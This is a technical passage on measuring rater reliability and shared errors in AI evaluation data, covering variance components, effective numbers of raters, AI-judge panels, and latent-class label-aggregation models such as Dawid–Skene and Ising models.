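Differences in how generously the raters scored were the largest rater effect in the data, accounting for 22% of the total sum of squares, compared with 0.7% for the systems. These differences did not affect the ranking because every rater scored every system, so they cancel, unlike the interaction between raters and systems. In the story comparison, each label was a choice between two models, so the rater variance there corresponds to this interaction and not to generosity.

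Sadab and Sakhawat also ran a D study. Its measure of reliability is the generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in the systems' average scores that comes from real differences between them:

G = σ_s² / [σ_s² + σ_sr²/n_r + σ_si²/n_i + σ_sir²/(n_i × n_r)]

Here n_r and n_i are the numbers of raters and items, σ_si² is the system-by-item variance, and σ_sir² is the remaining variance. Adding items shrinks only the last two terms, so with three raters no number of items would bring G to 0.8, a conventional standard. Sadab and Sakhawat report a G of 0.336 for the existing data and estimate that reaching 0.8 would take 27 raters.

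Those two figures are probably optimistic. The usual estimate of σ_s² starts by subtracting the mean square for the interaction from the mean square for systems, which gives a negative number here. Analysts normally replace a negative variance with zero, and G would then be zero for any number of raters. The data therefore show that more raters are needed, but not how many would be enough.

### Scores, harm ratings and safety judgments

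Raj's analysis of PRISM estimates how much raters' baselines vary by modeling a rater's score as an offset, plus a slope multiplied by a reward model's score, plus noise. The offsets have a variance of 115.7, a standard deviation of nearly 11 points on a 100-point scale. The residual standard deviation is 23.5 points, so offsets make up about 17% of the variance that the reward model leaves unexplained. However, the residual figure comes from a fit that pooled all raters, so it may already include the differences between them, in which case the share would be 21%.

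Some of this variance may come from the items. PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, so someone who asked easy questions may have received better answers and looked like a generous rater. The reward model's score corrects for this only to the extent that the score measures quality. A rater's offset cancels when that rater compares two responses, so offsets affect average scores much more than preference labels.

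A model that works for scores can fail for preferences. Raj used the estimated variances to predict how much prediction error would fall if the model allowed for each rater's offset and slope. For PRISM, the prediction was 8.4%, close to the actual 8.6%. For the five-point preferences in MultiPref, the prediction was 18%, but the actual reduction was 0.5%. Raj attributes the failure to the assumption of normally distributed effects, which doesn't suit MultiPref's labels.

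*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) separates rater variance from item variance more cleanly, because 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variance in ratings. Raters' traits, such as education and experience of online abuse, explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits.

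These percentages are lower bounds on the variance between prompts and between raters, because people with the same measured traits can still differ. When each person gives 150 ratings, even a rater share of 0.069 adds 149 × 0.069, or about 10, to the design effect for the average rating. Li and colleagues say that most of the variation is at the prompt level, but that depends on their selection of prompts, which deliberately included many borderline requests. A set with more plainly harmless and plainly dangerous requests would have more variance between prompts and a smaller rater share.

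Some of the variance left after accounting for raters and items comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They also found that when two PluriHarms prompts made the same request in different words, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. If each rater labels each item only once, a crossed model can't distinguish this inconsistency from a stable personal opinion about the item.

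Ghafouri and colleagues also divided the spread of each rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the spread across randomly grouped prompts. The variance of this ratio was 0.036 between themes and 0.008 between raters. Inconsistency therefore seemed to depend more on the theme than on the rater. However, the ratio also rises when the prompts in a theme differ in harmfulness, so some of the variance between themes may not reflect inconsistency.

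*DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a collection of over 2.5 million safety ratings that covers only 1,340 chatbot conversations. The total is so large because dozens of raters judged each conversation, and each rater answered many questions about it.

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted Bayesian multilevel models to judgments by 252 raters, covering about 101,000 rater-conversation pairs. Such models can include demographic groups and their combinations as well as raters and conversations. In one conversation, a user mentions going to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% judged the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

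If the two groups were equally large, that gap would give two raters from the same group a correlation of roughly 0.1 on this conversation. A model with only one intercept per rater and one per conversation would not capture this correlation, because the groups differ on this conversation but not necessarily on others. The researchers picked this example, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. They also removed 31 raters, partly for disagreeing unusually often with others, which can lower the estimated variance between raters.

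Crossed models can also help when each rater sees only a few items. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected 1,053 ratings of 200 dialogues about films. About five raters scored each dialogue on 18 qualities. In a crossed model, the share of variance due to dialogues, which is the reliability of a single rater's score, ranged from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. Averaging the scores of about five raters raised these reliabilities to 0.41 and 0.69.

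A one-way model, which ignores who gave each rating, put the ICC by dialogue at zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. Müller and colleagues conclude that differences in severity between raters had hidden the differences between dialogues. That explanation is doubtful, because their crossed measure also counts severity against reliability:

(dialogue variance) / (dialogue variance + rater variance + residual variance)

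A one-way model combines rater and residual variance, so the two models should give similar answers when raters see random dialogues. The one-way ICC for accuracy should have been near 0.30, since Krippendorff's alpha, which also penalises differences in severity, was 0.28. The zeros therefore probably come from failed fits. An analyst who finds a variance of exactly zero should check it with another method.

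The 18 answers are also strongly correlated, including those about satisfaction, trust and intention to use. Müller and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences every answer. A rater's 18 answers about a dialogue therefore provide much less than 18 independent pieces of evidence about it.

### Where a shared habit goes in the model

A habit that all raters share doesn't add to the rater variance, so it ends up in other terms of the model. If all seven story readers shared an extra liking for GPT-5's style, it would be included in β₀, the logistic model's overall preference for GPT-5. If the liking depended on the story, it would be included in the pair effects. Readers tended to favour whichever story had shorter sentences, and GPT-5 usually wrote shorter sentences than GPT-4o. The model can't show whether this preference reflects better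 writing or a taste that seven students at one university happened to share.

In the emoji data, each extra emoji raised a score by about 0.16 points on average, and the systems averaged between 2.6 and 4.9 emojis. That range corresponds to almost 0.4 points, about as much as the gap in score between the best and worst systems. The interaction includes only the differences between raters in how much they liked extra emojis, so their average liking appears as a difference in quality between systems.

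A crossed model would find no rater variance and the same large item variance in both worlds of the earlier example, even though the item variance comes from the truth in one and from length in the other.

A developer who has recruited raters from several pools can add an effect for each pool and one for each combination of pool and item. The variance of the pool-and-item effects measures errors on particular items that raters in one pool share but other pools don't make. Estimating it requires several pools that judge the same items, and two pools would give only a very rough estimate. Even with many pools, a mistake that all of them make still counts as a property of the item.

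## Measuring shared errors against trusted answers

If every pool of raters makes the same mistake on an item, the mistake looks like a property of the item unless someone knows the right answer. With trusted answers to a sample of items, an analyst can check directly whether raters tend to be wrong on the same ones.

### From error records to an effective number

The analyst gives each rater a record with a 1 for every item the rater got wrong and a 0 for every item the rater got right. The correlation between two such records, called phi, is

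φ = (share of items both got wrong − e₁e₂) / √[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

where e₁ and e₂ are the two raters' error rates. If they are wrong on 20% and 30% of items, independent mistakes would coincide on 6% of items. If their mistakes coincide on 12%, φ is 0.33. Averaging φ over all pairs of raters gives the mean error correlation ρ, and Kish's formula, k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ], turns that into an effective number of raters.

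To find the margin of error, the analyst repeatedly resamples whole items, as in the bootstrap described earlier. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this 10,000 times for nine AI models that had each judged 1,000 items. When smaller samples of the items were used, the estimate became stable at about 200 to 300 items. Those models were wrong on about a third of items, and raters who make fewer mistakes would need more items for an equally stable estimate. This margin of error reflects only the choice of items, so if the raters are themselves a sample from a larger pool, the analyst should resample them as well.

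Human datasets are rarely complete enough for this. Each MultiPref item has labels from four of 227 raters, so two raters have only two or three items in common on average. The analyst can pool the pairs instead. Let e be the overall error rate and w the share of all pairs of labels on the same item in which both are wrong. Then

mean error correlation ≈ (w − e²) / [e(1 − e)]

This is the ICC by item, calculated on errors instead of choices. For the earlier raters who believed a fluent falsehood, e was 20% and w was 11%, which gives an ICC of 0.44. Trusted answers to 300 MultiPref items would let us check 1,800 pairs of ratings for shared errors.

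*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different measure, the share of questions two models both get wrong on which they give the same answer. This way, accurate models don't look dependent merely because they agree on correct answers. The measure is useless when raters choose between two responses, because two raters who are both wrong must have picked the same one. It could work when raters choose the best of four responses, as in Community Alignment. Two raters who each picked one of the three wrong responses at random would match a third of the time.

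### Three summaries of the same correlations

The error-correlation matrix is a table of the correlations between each pair of raters' errors. Software can find the weighted combination of raters' errors that varies most across items, then the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variances of these combinations are the matrix's eigenvalues, written λ, and with k raters they add up to k. Every eigenvalue is 1 if the errors are independent, while the first is k and the rest are zero if all raters make the same mistakes.

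Two other measures of the effective number use these eigenvalues. One divides k by the largest eigenvalue. The other, the participation ratio, is (Σλ)²/Σλ². They can differ a lot from Kish's figure:

| Panel | Raters | Kish | k/λ_max | (Σλ)²/Σλ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up: five raters with correlations of 0.5, five independent | 10 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Kohli | 9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | about 3.9 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 6.7 |

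Kish's figure is right for a plain average of raters with similar error rates. In the made-up panel, the average of the ten raters' errors has the same variance as an average of five independent ones. Dividing by the largest eigenvalue gives the figure for the worst possible weighting, so the result never exceeds Kish's figure. The two are equal when every pair of raters has the same correlation, and a large gap between them is a sign that some raters form a cluster.

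The participation ratio equals k/[1 + (k − 1)q], where q is the mean of the squared correlations. Squaring shrinks weak correlations to near zero. A hundred raters with correlations of 0.1 count as about 9 independent raters by Kish's formula and about 50 by the participation ratio. Squaring also removes the sign, so the measure treats raters whose mistakes offset each other the same as raters whose mistakes coincide.

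Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, prove that a panel with a higher participation ratio can have a less accurate average. They compare two panels of four judges. The first consists of two pairs of duplicates, with no correlation between the pairs, and its participation ratio and Kish figure are both 2. In the second, every pair of judges has a correlation of 0.5. Its participation ratio is higher, at 2.3, but its Kish figure is 1.6 and the squared error of its average is 25% larger. For 32 AI judges on three sets of items, the same errors gave Kish figures of 2.0 to 2.2 and participation ratios of 3.5 to 4.4. A paper that reports an "effective number" should therefore state which formula it used.

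### Panels of AI judges

AI models suit this kind of study because every model can judge every item at little cost. Kohli used items from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority choice of these people as the trusted answer. The nine models, from seven developers, had a mean error correlation of 0.39, and the effective number of independent judges was 2.2. The models' majority choice was right on 72% of items, about the same as the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On RewardBench, a set of preference items with known answers, the effective number was 2.0.

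Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer (about 0.44) than between models from different developers (about 0.39). Recruiting human raters from several vendors might likewise add less independence than the number of vendors suggests.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows how shared errors can change a conclusion. Its ten judges, equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, compared better and worse responses in random samples of 100 items from one category of RewardBench. A test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, while a test that used one average per item found one in 52%. In 28% of samples, only the first test found a significant difference. This happened in 22% of samples of factual items and at most 2% of samples of mathematics items.

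Averaging the votes on each item first would remove the same false precision from human data. But when a few raters label most of the items, the analyst still needs the crossed models described earlier.

The paper also looked for clusters of judges that had outvoted the rest. Removing one cluster corrected the majority on 104 of the 319 items that the full panel got wrong. Some of these corrections would happen by chance, because the test tried several clusters on items where the panel was already known to be wrong. A developer could run a similar check by removing one vendor's raters at a time and counting how many majorities become right and how many become wrong.

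### Allowing for difficult items

Raters' errors can be correlated just because some items are harder than others. Suppose each rater is wrong on 5% of easy items and 35% of hard ones, and that half the items are hard. Even if raters err independently on every item, their error correlation is 0.14. With enough raters, the majority would still very likely be right on each item, because each rater is right more often than not even on hard ones. An analyst may therefore want to measure the correlation that remains among items of similar difficulty.

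A stratified permutation test checks whether raters share more errors than item difficulty alone would produce, by comparing the data with shuffled copies. The analyst divides the items into groups of similar difficulty, called strata, and shuffles each rater's record of right and wrong answers separately within each stratum. Each rater's error rate within each stratum stays the same, but any other tendency for raters to err on the same items disappears. The mean correlation between raters' errors across many shuffled copies estimates the correlation due to difficulty alone.

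Kohli divided the items into three strata by how much the 100 people had disagreed. The 10,000 shuffled copies of the data had a mean correlation of 0.06, and none came close to the real data's 0.39. Three strata are coarse, however. The panel's majority did 22 percentage points worse than independent judges would have done, and difficulty explained 7% of that gap with three strata and 13.5% with ten.

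The result also depends on which models' errors are used to measure item difficulty. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a mean error correlation of 0.47 among six leading models on RewardBench. Adjusting for difficulty left that figure unchanged when difficulty was based on smaller models' errors, but lowered it to 0.28 when difficulty was based on the other leading models' errors. The second adjustment removes more of the correlation because it counts any mistake that the leading models tend to share as difficulty.

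Adjusting for item difficulty can give very different results depending on how difficulty is measured. The raters who believed a fluent falsehood split about nine to one on every item, even when the majority was wrong. Stratifying by disagreement would therefore class all the items as equally easy and leave the correlation at 0.44, but stratifying by error rate would separate the misleading items from the rest and reduce the correlation to zero, even though the majority would still be wrong on every misleading item. An analyst should therefore also report the unadjusted correlation, and measure difficulty by something other than the same raters' mistakes.

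### The human estimate from ChaosNLI

Kohli also estimated the effective number for people and got 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 out of ten on three sets of ChaosNLI items, about twice the figures for the AI panels. Kohli takes the difference as a sign that the deficit is specific to AI judges, but the method can't support that conclusion.

To make a panel of ten, Kohli drew ten labels for each item from the pooled answers of the 100 people. The first label on one item and the first label on the next came from different people, so if two people shared a habit that most others lacked, the panel would not preserve the correlation between their answers. The ten labels for a given item are independent by construction. The three figures, which correspond to correlations of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, therefore measure only how much disagreement varied from item to item.

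The trusted answers create a second problem. They are the majority choices of the same 100 people, so a mistake that most of them make is treated as the right answer. In world B of the earlier example, the raters follow length, which points to the correct answer on only 70% of items. Ten of these raters would show no error correlation, and count as ten independent raters, if they were scored against the majority of a large group of such raters. Their error correlation is 0.42 when they are scored against the correct answers, and they count as 2.1.

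Because the people's majority answer served as the key, all nine AI judges could be marked wrong together, but a majority of the people could not. A fair comparison would need codes identifying each rater, several items rated by both people in each pair, and an answer key from outside both groups.

If the target is what a population prefers, the 100 people's answers are a reasonable standard. Li and colleagues compared the share of AI judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. They then calculated how many people, drawn at random for each item, would differ from the full group's shares by as much as the judges did. Their 32 judges matched the full group about as closely as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 such people would. The calculation assumes idealized people who answer independently, so the figures don't compare AI judges with a real rater pool.

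Developers could score human raters in the same way. For a choice between two responses, let h be the share of users who prefer the first one. Then

effective number = average of h(1 − h) / average squared error of the pool's share

If users divide evenly on every item and a vendor's 50 raters typically miss the true share by 20 percentage points, the effective number of raters is 0.25/0.04, or about six. Unlike Kish's figure, this number falls when all the raters lean the same way.

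### People checked against an outside standard

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied human labels for whether a summary is faithful to its source document. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. They suspected that people accept a summary if most of it is right. They had five AI models score each sentence, then compared the human label for the summary with the lowest sentence score, which follows the usual definition, and with the average score. On two of four benchmarks, the average matched the human labels better for all five models. On the other two, it did so for three.

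One of the two clear results, from HaluEval, is weak evidence about raters because its labels did not come from people reading summaries. HaluEval assumes that existing news summaries are faithful and uses ChatGPT to write unfaithful versions. In several of the other datasets, raters marked individual errors instead of giving an overall verdict, so raters who overlooked some errors could produce the same pattern without averaging anything.

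The manual review is better evidence of human mistakes. Zhang and colleagues looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. Excluding HaluEval, they confirmed that 37 of the 51 flagged sentences were unsupported. The sample is small, and the researchers did the review themselves, labelling only flagged sentences. Some of the errors were trivial, such as stray text from a web page.

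Others were errors of fact. One summary described Barcelona as six points clear, but according to the article, the team's manager was six games from winning the title. That summary came from SummEval, a dataset in which a summary counts as faithful only if every rater gives it the top score for consistency. Every rater whose score counted had missed the mistake, so their agreement would have looked like strong evidence that the summary was faithful. The benchmarks provide only one combined label per summary, so nobody can use them to calculate the correlation between individual raters' errors.

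*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compared SummEval's crowd labels with expert ones. When the crowd and AI models gave different scores, the experts were usually closer to the models, even when the models had little confidence, so developers can use disagreements between people and a model to find labels to check. This won't catch mistakes that both make, and both can favour long responses. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for labels from people and AI, therefore jointly estimates whether a label is correct and whether a lasting shared bias is present.

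### When the trusted answers are wrong

Errors in the answer key can make independent raters look dependent, because each wrong answer in the key counts every rater who got that item right as wrong. A key that has the same bias as the raters hides their shared errors, which makes them look more independent than they are. The table gives the error correlation and effective number for ten raters in the two earlier worlds.

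| Answer key | World A: raters follow the truth | World B: raters follow length |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0 (10 effective raters) | 0.42 (2.1) |
| Wrong on a random 5% of items | 0.14 (4.4) | 0.43 (2.1) |
| Always the longer response | 0.42 (2.1) | 0 (10) |

If the experts who supply the trusted answers always prefer the longer response, the results reverse. Raters who choose by length seem accurate and independent, while those who choose correctly seem to share a bias, so a developer who trusted these experts would dismiss the wrong raters.

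Random errors in the trusted answers affect the measured error correlation most when raters are accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reversed 10% of its trusted answers at random, and the mean error correlation rose only from 0.206 to 0.226. But its judges were right on only about 63% of items, so reversing an answer changed their apparent error rates fairly little. If independent raters are right 95% of the time and 5% of the trusted answers are wrong, the raters' measured errors will have a correlation of 0.45. The same paper found a correlation of 0.56 among three leading models that matched the trusted answers on 91–93% of items, and mistakes in those answers could account for part of it.

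Such mistakes occur in well-known tests. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 AI models got the same 160 questions wrong in MMLU-Pro, a test with over 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Of the questions reported as checked, all but one had a wrong official answer or more than one correct option. An analyst should recheck the items that nearly every rater gets wrong before counting them as shared errors.

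Imperfect experts may also explain most of the apparent dependence among OpenAI's summary raters. Majorities of three raters matched the researchers on 77% of comparisons, instead of the 81% expected from independent raters. But the researchers agreed with each other on only 73%, which implies that each was right about 84% of the time if they made their mistakes independently. Majorities of three fully independent raters would then have matched them on only about 78%, so there is little sign of shared error among the raters. However, the raters had learned from the researchers' own choices, so the two groups may have shared biases that comparing them could not reveal.

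Raters can also check each other's work. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses VariErr, a dataset in which raters explained their labels and later judged whether each label and explanation made sense. The paper takes two standards from these judgments, the label with the most approval for each item and each rater's validated interpretation. Both can expose slips of attention, but they still depend on the raters' own judgment, so raters who have all misread the instructions will approve each other's explanations.

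A developer can avoid relying on anyone's judgment by using items with checkable answers, such as calculations or programs that must pass a test. The developer can also copy a correct response and change one fact. If some altered copies are longer than the original and others are shorter, the results can also show whether length influences raters' choices. The original response still needs checking, because it may already contain errors. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that 24 of 27 flagged sentences were unsupported in HaluEval summaries that were supposed to be faithful. These items measure shared errors of fact. Raters who rarely miss a wrong date may still share a taste for flattery that other users dislike, and the developer needs a separate sample of users to measure that.

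## Estimating common factors without trusted answers

Developers often have few or no trusted answers, but they can still fit a latent-variable model, which treats the correct answer to each item as unobserved and infers it from the pattern of labels. More complex versions add common factors to separate shared errors from the estimated answers. Much of this work comes from medicine, where researchers evaluate diagnostic tests without a perfect test to compare them with, and from educational testing.

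### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene published the standard model in 1979, and Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, review it along with its successors. Each item has a hidden correct label t, and a share π_t of items have t as their correct label. Each rater j has a confusion matrix C_j, a table of the probabilities of giving each label y when the correct label is t. The probability of the k labels on one item is

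P(labels) = Σ_t π_t × C_1(t, y_1) × C_2(t, y_2) × … × C_k(t, y_k)

Multiplying this over all items gives the likelihood of the dataset. The model can multiply the raters' probabilities only because it assumes conditional independence.

Dawid and Skene maximized the likelihood with the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm. It starts from a rough guess, such as the majority label on each item, and then repeats two steps:

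1. Use the current confusion matrices to calculate, by Bayes' rule, how probable each label is to be the correct one for each item.
2. Use those probabilities to recalculate the confusion matrices and the shares π_t.

The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

The Dawid–Skene model improves on a majority vote by giving better raters more weight. On Bluebird, a set of 108 items labelled by 39 Mechanical Turk workers, majority voting was wrong on 21.3% of items and the model on 12.0%. On a set of 800 questions about whether one text implies another, the error rate fell from 10.3% to 7.3%.

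Shared errors undermine this weighting. If both responses are equally likely to be correct, a vote from a rater with 80% accuracy multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen response by 0.8/0.2, or four. Three matching votes from such raters give odds of 64 to 1. If two of the raters copied the third, the odds should still be 4 to 1, but the model counts the copied votes as independent.

The model also overrates the people who share errors, because agreement is its only evidence of accuracy. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives exact formulas for three tests that show how this works. In the simplest case, each response is correct on half the items, and rater j is right with probability p_j whichever response is correct. The correlation between the labels of raters 1 and 2 is then (2p_1 − 1)(2p_2 − 1), which leads to

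(2p_1 − 1)² = r_12 × r_13 / r_23

where r_12 is the correlation between raters 1 and 2, and so on. If all three correlations rise because of a shared error, the estimated accuracies rise with them.

### Three freelancers and three raters from one vendor

Suppose six people label a very large set of items. Three are freelancers who work separately and are each right 80% of the time. The other three work for a vendor and use its guide, which gives the correct response for 70% of items. Each independently follows the guide on 95% of items and goes against it on the rest, so each is right 68% of the time (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05).

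A Dawid–Skene model with one accuracy per rater ranks the two groups in the wrong order, estimating that the vendor's raters are 95% accurate and the freelancers 62%. Two of the vendor's raters agree on 90.5% of items and two freelancers on only 68%, so the hidden label that best fits the votes is the guide's verdict rather than the correct answer.

The analyst can fix this by adding a second hidden variable for the guide's verdict. The labels from the vendor's raters then depend on the guide's verdict, which depends on the correct answer, while the freelancers' labels depend on the correct answer directly. With enough items, this model recovers the true accuracies.

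| Method | Freelancers' estimated accuracy | Vendor raters' estimated accuracy | Items answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | – | – | 78.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 62% | 95% | 69.7% |
| Model that includes the guide | 80% | 68% | 89.6% |

If all three freelancers choose B on an item and all three of the vendor's raters choose A, the Dawid–Skene model gives A a probability of over 99.9%. The model with the guide gives B a probability of 96.5%. In that model, the freelancers' votes favor B by 64 to 1, while the vendor's three votes together favor A by only about 2.3 to 1, because they mostly reflect what the guide recommends.

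If one freelancer switches to A, the vote is four to two for A, but the model with the guide still gives B a probability of 63%. The vendor's three raters together never outweigh a single freelancer, so this model always picks the answer that most freelancers chose.

### Checking for agreement that the model does not explain

The usual check is to fit the Dawid–Skene model and compare the observed correlation between each pair of raters with the correlation the model predicts. The difference is the residual correlation. A value well above zero suggests that the two raters share something besides the correct answer.

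The same comparison works with agreement rates:

| Pair | Actual agreement | Agreement predicted by Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|
| Two freelancers | 68% | 53% |
| Two of the vendor's raters | 90.5% | 90.4% |
| One of each | 61% | 61% |

The check correctly detects that the model is wrong, but it flags the freelancers, whose errors are independent. The model's estimate of the correct answer is the vendor raters' shared verdict, so their agreement needs no further explanation.

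Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which gave correlated results among people who had the disease. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of settings. Residual correlations flagged the dependent pair in only 12.1% of datasets, but flagged the pair of independent tests in 64.9%. The check worked better when the independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones. It found some problem in 74.3% of datasets, so it is more useful as a general warning than for identifying which raters share errors. The latent class model typically overestimated the share of disease cases that the dependent tests detected, by a median of 9 percentage points.

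*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) suggests fitting the model to different subsets of at least three raters and comparing the results. The formula for three raters puts a freelancer's accuracy at 80% when the freelancer is grouped with the other freelancers, but at 62% when grouped with two of the vendor's raters. The mismatch shows that conditional independence fails somewhere, but not which estimate to believe.

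With exactly three raters and two possible labels, there are no restrictions to test, because the model has seven parameters to fit the votes' seven free probabilities. With J raters, there are 2^J − 2J − 2 restrictions to test, which is six for four raters and 50 for six. Passing these tests does not prove independence. In the earlier example where every rater follows length, the model fits perfectly and every subset of raters gives the same wrong estimate.

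Most pairs of MultiPref raters rated too few of the same items for an analyst to estimate each pair's residual correlation. The analyst could instead average the residuals by type of pair and compare, for example, pairs of crowdworkers with pairs of graduates.

### Groups with a common source

The model with the guide is a small version of a method that Ibrahim and colleagues describe for dependent raters. In this method, each group of raters has a hidden verdict on every item. Raters in a group are independent once that verdict is known, and the groups' verdicts are independent once the correct answer is known. *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory* (Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney, 2013) gives a reason to expect such groups. Workers often rely on the same sources, and false reports, such as a premature obituary of Steve Jobs, can spread widely.

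If the analyst doesn't know the groups, an algorithm can look for clusters of raters whose labels are highly correlated. The analyst then fits a Dawid–Skene model within each group to estimate its verdicts, and combines them across groups. In a simulation with 80 raters in four groups, this was more accurate than ignoring the groups. However, raters' labels can also be correlated because they are correct. The freelancers' labels have a correlation of 0.36 with each other and 0.22 with those of the vendor's raters, so an algorithm might also class the freelancers as a group with a common source.

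### Random effects for items

Shared errors don't always come in groups. A tricky item may mislead everyone to some degree. A random-effects latent class model represents this with a common factor f_i, which varies from item to item:

log odds that rater j is right on item i = a_j + b_j × f_i

Here a_j is the rater's general ability, and b_j, the loading, measures how strongly the factor affects that rater. The factor usually has a normal distribution. In *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, Erosheva and Joutard trace this version of the model to a 1996 paper by Qu and colleagues. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters are under strain. If that strain affected many raters at once, which they call "correlated rater state bias", it would be a similar common factor.

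A simpler version gives every rater the same ability and loading, and describes the dependence with a single correlation. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* applies it to seven AI models that judged each answer ten times. A latent class model that assumed independent verdicts was used to calculate 95% intervals for how often each AI model accepts wrong answers. None of the intervals, across all 42 combinations of AI model, prompt and test set, contained the rate calculated from human labels. After the correlation was added, 90% of the intervals for the more balanced of the two test sets contained that rate.

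This version does not need rater codes, but without trusted answers it needs at least five labels per item for almost all parameter values. With four labels, two different sets of accuracies and correlations can predict exactly the same votes. MultiPref has four labels per item, so an analyst who ignored its rater codes could not rely on this method.

### Interactions between pairs of raters

An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, adds a separate term for each pair of raters. Let v_j be 1 if rater j votes for response A and 0 otherwise. If the correct answer is t, then

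P(votes) is proportional to exp[Σ_j h_j(t) v_j + Σ_{j<k} w_jk(t) v_j v_k]

Each h_j sets rater j's own tendency to vote for A, and a positive w_jk makes it more likely that raters j and k both vote for A. Unlike a group model, this model allows overlapping connections between raters, for example when one rater shares a vendor with some colleagues and a first language with others.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three AI judges. Judges 1 and 3 tend to vote alike, while judge 2 tends to differ from both. Suppose judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes. An analyst who knows each judge's accuracy exactly but assumes independence would put the probability that the answer is yes at 97%. The correct probability is 4%, because judges 2 and 3 rarely vote yes together, and this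 pattern of votes occurs on 0.5% of items when the answer is no but only 0.02% when it is yes.

In tests with six AI judges, Ising models were right on 90% of items about relevance, 79% about toxicity and 68% about summaries. A weighted vote that treated the judges as independent was right on 82%, 72% and 61%.

The drawback is that each pair of raters needs its own interaction parameter. Six judges form 15 pairs, but MultiPref's 227 raters form 25,651. Balasubramanian and colleagues show how a factor model can reduce the number of parameters. If one common factor weakly affects all the raters, the interaction between two of them is approximately the product of their loadings, so the analyst needs to estimate only one loading per rater.

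### Factor analysis and cultural consensus

Factor analysis estimates a few hidden variables that explain the correlations between many raters. To look for shared errors, an analyst can subtract each item's average label and each rater's average label, then analyse the residuals. This can reveal a cluster of raters who deviate from the average in similar ways, but it removes any error that affects all raters equally. The subtraction also makes the residuals of independent raters negatively correlated. With six equally noisy raters whose errors are unrelated, the correlation between any two raters' residuals is −0.2.

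*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) estimates quality and the shared errors together instead of subtracting an average. It separates direct links between particular judges from factors that affect many judges. One version then takes the strongest factor as quality and treats the others as sources of shared error. When AI judges scored peer reviews of scientific papers, one of these other factors had a correlation of about 0.49 with review length.

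Cultural consensus theory, which Romney and colleagues developed in anthropology, also interprets the strongest factor as knowledge. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) describes it as a theory of when agreement implies knowledge. The researcher doesn't know the culture's answers or who knows them best. For yes-or-no questions, the researcher corrects the agreement between each pair of people for guessing, then runs a factor analysis on the corrected values. A person's loading on the first factor estimates how much they know. By convention, the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, as a sign that people share one set of beliefs.

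The six raters in the example would pass this test, and the vendor's raters would seem the most knowledgeable. That conclusion would be right if the researcher wanted to learn the vendor's guide. The theory suits questions about what a group believes, because a belief that everyone shares is part of what the researcher wants to measure. If the target is a correct answer, the first factor may reflect an error the raters share.

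### Models from educational testing

Researchers in educational testing faced a related problem with essays marked by several people. The standard models treated each mark as separate evidence about the student, so the estimate of the student's ability seemed to approach perfect precision as more people marked the same essay. But extra markers can only show how good that essay is, and the student might have done better or worse on another topic.

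The hierarchical rater model, which Patz and colleagues published in 2002, adds an ideal mark for each essay between the student's ability and the raters' marks. Ability determines the probability of each possible ideal mark, and each rater's actual mark depends on the ideal mark and on the rater's severity and consistency. More raters make the estimate of the ideal mark more precise, but only more essays can remove the remaining uncertainty about ability.

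The number of prompts limits a comparison of two AI models in the same way. If 20 raters judge 50 prompts and the models are about equally good, treating the 1,000 labels as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for one model's win rate. Even if we knew the correct verdict on every prompt, the standard error would be 7.1 points.

The hierarchical rater model still assumes that raters are independent once the ideal mark is known. If they all misread an essay in the same way, the error becomes part of the essay's estimated ideal mark.

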